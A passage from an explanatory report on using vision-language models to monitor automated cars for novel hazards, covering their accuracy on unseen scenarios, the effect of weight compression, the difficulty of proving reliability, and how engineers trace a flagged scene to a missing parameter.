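These results refute the general claim that no monitor can detect a novelty in operation. A language model can flag traffic lights on a truck even when no parameter describes how traffic lights are mounted, because the camera image contains the necessary information and the model has learned enough about roads to use it.

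The tests are much weaker evidence that a monitor will detect the next novelty. The researchers knew about the truck before they built the tests, and a recent model may well have learned about it from reports of the incident. Developers could properly test whether a monitor detects new novelties by finalizing the monitor and its prompt, then asking people who had not worked on it to invent scenarios.

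Adejumo and colleagues found that their monitor was much less accurate on scenarios it had not seen in training. After extra training on some clips, it was 94% accurate on other clips of the same scenarios. On groups of scenarios it had not seen, its accuracy fell to about 73%, below the 82% it reached without the extra training. Brusnicki's small model also learned from the same photograph collection as its test pictures, so its 91% detection rate may not carry over to new kinds of anomaly.

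How well a monitor works also depends on the type of mistake the car makes. In a variant of their test, Adejumo's monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign in an advertisement. It caught only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard that looked unusual, such as a fire hose across the road, and missing these cases is likely to do more harm.

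No language model can recover information that its input leaves out, such as the air temperature in the take-off example.

### The monitor has an envelope too

A vision-language model has its own training distribution, which a carmaker that buys the model usually cannot inspect, so the gaps can be surprising. Half of the 42 errors in Adejumo's variant came from a single family of scenarios involving a mural on the road. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tested a small vision-language model on scenes whose danger depends on how people relate to each other, such as a child running away from a parent. Averaged over four questions, the model flagged 68% of the anomalous frames and 76% of the ordinary ones. When asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous or unusual, it flagged every frame. A larger model might do much better, but the developers would have to test it to know.

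Small technical changes can also make a monitor miss most hazards. Runwal and colleagues compressed their model by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. On still pictures, the compressed model performed about as well as a less compressed one. On video, it detected only 7 of 66 hazards, down from 51. Checking only overall accuracy would not have revealed this failure. Accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because most of the clips were ordinary and the compressed model flagged fewer of them.

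In their hazard analysis, Runwal and colleagues require the monitor to detect at least 90% of hazards and at least 80% of its alarms to be correct. They report that it meets the second target, but this result comes from still pictures, 79% of which showed road damage. On video, only 38% of the alarms were correct, and the monitor missed both targets. They rightly conclude that it must not be the only safety layer.

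Even a monitor that passed would be hard to prove reliable. If it detected all 29 of 29 randomly chosen anomalies, its developers could be about 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of anomalies like them, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But they would have to choose the 29 at random from all the anomalies that the cars will meet, and nobody has a list of those. A second monitor would be just as hard to prove reliable, and it may fail together with the first if both use the same dirty camera.

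Developers should specify the conditions under which the monitor itself is meant to work, and retest it after every change to the model, its prompt or its compression. They should also keep the simple range checks, which need far less verification.

### From a flag to a missing parameter

Suppose a monitor flags "traffic light on a truck". This description is useful, but engineers still have to find out what caused the car's error. They might simulate 100 encounters with lights standing upright on the truck and 100 with lights lying flat. If the car brakes wrongly in 62 of the first set and 3 of the second, a parameter for "traffic lights on trucks" would be too broad because it ignores orientation. The engineers would also have to test whether the error depends on the lights being switched off or on their distance from the car.

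They then have to decide whether to exclude the condition or change the software. Here they would probably change the software, for example so that the car ignores traffic lights that move with a vehicle. They need new tests to show that this works and that the car still stops at a temporary signal on a parked trailer. The language model's explanation cannot replace those tests, especially when reordering a list of objects can reverse the model's answer.

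For now, the slow models are more useful to developers on recorded drives, where a delay of 47 seconds does not matter and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time instead of making a car brake on a motorway. A monitor like Adejumo's would suit this work because it checks for wrong reactions as well as strange scenes. The engineers should also check a random sample of the drives that it did not flag, because otherwise they will not learn what it misses.
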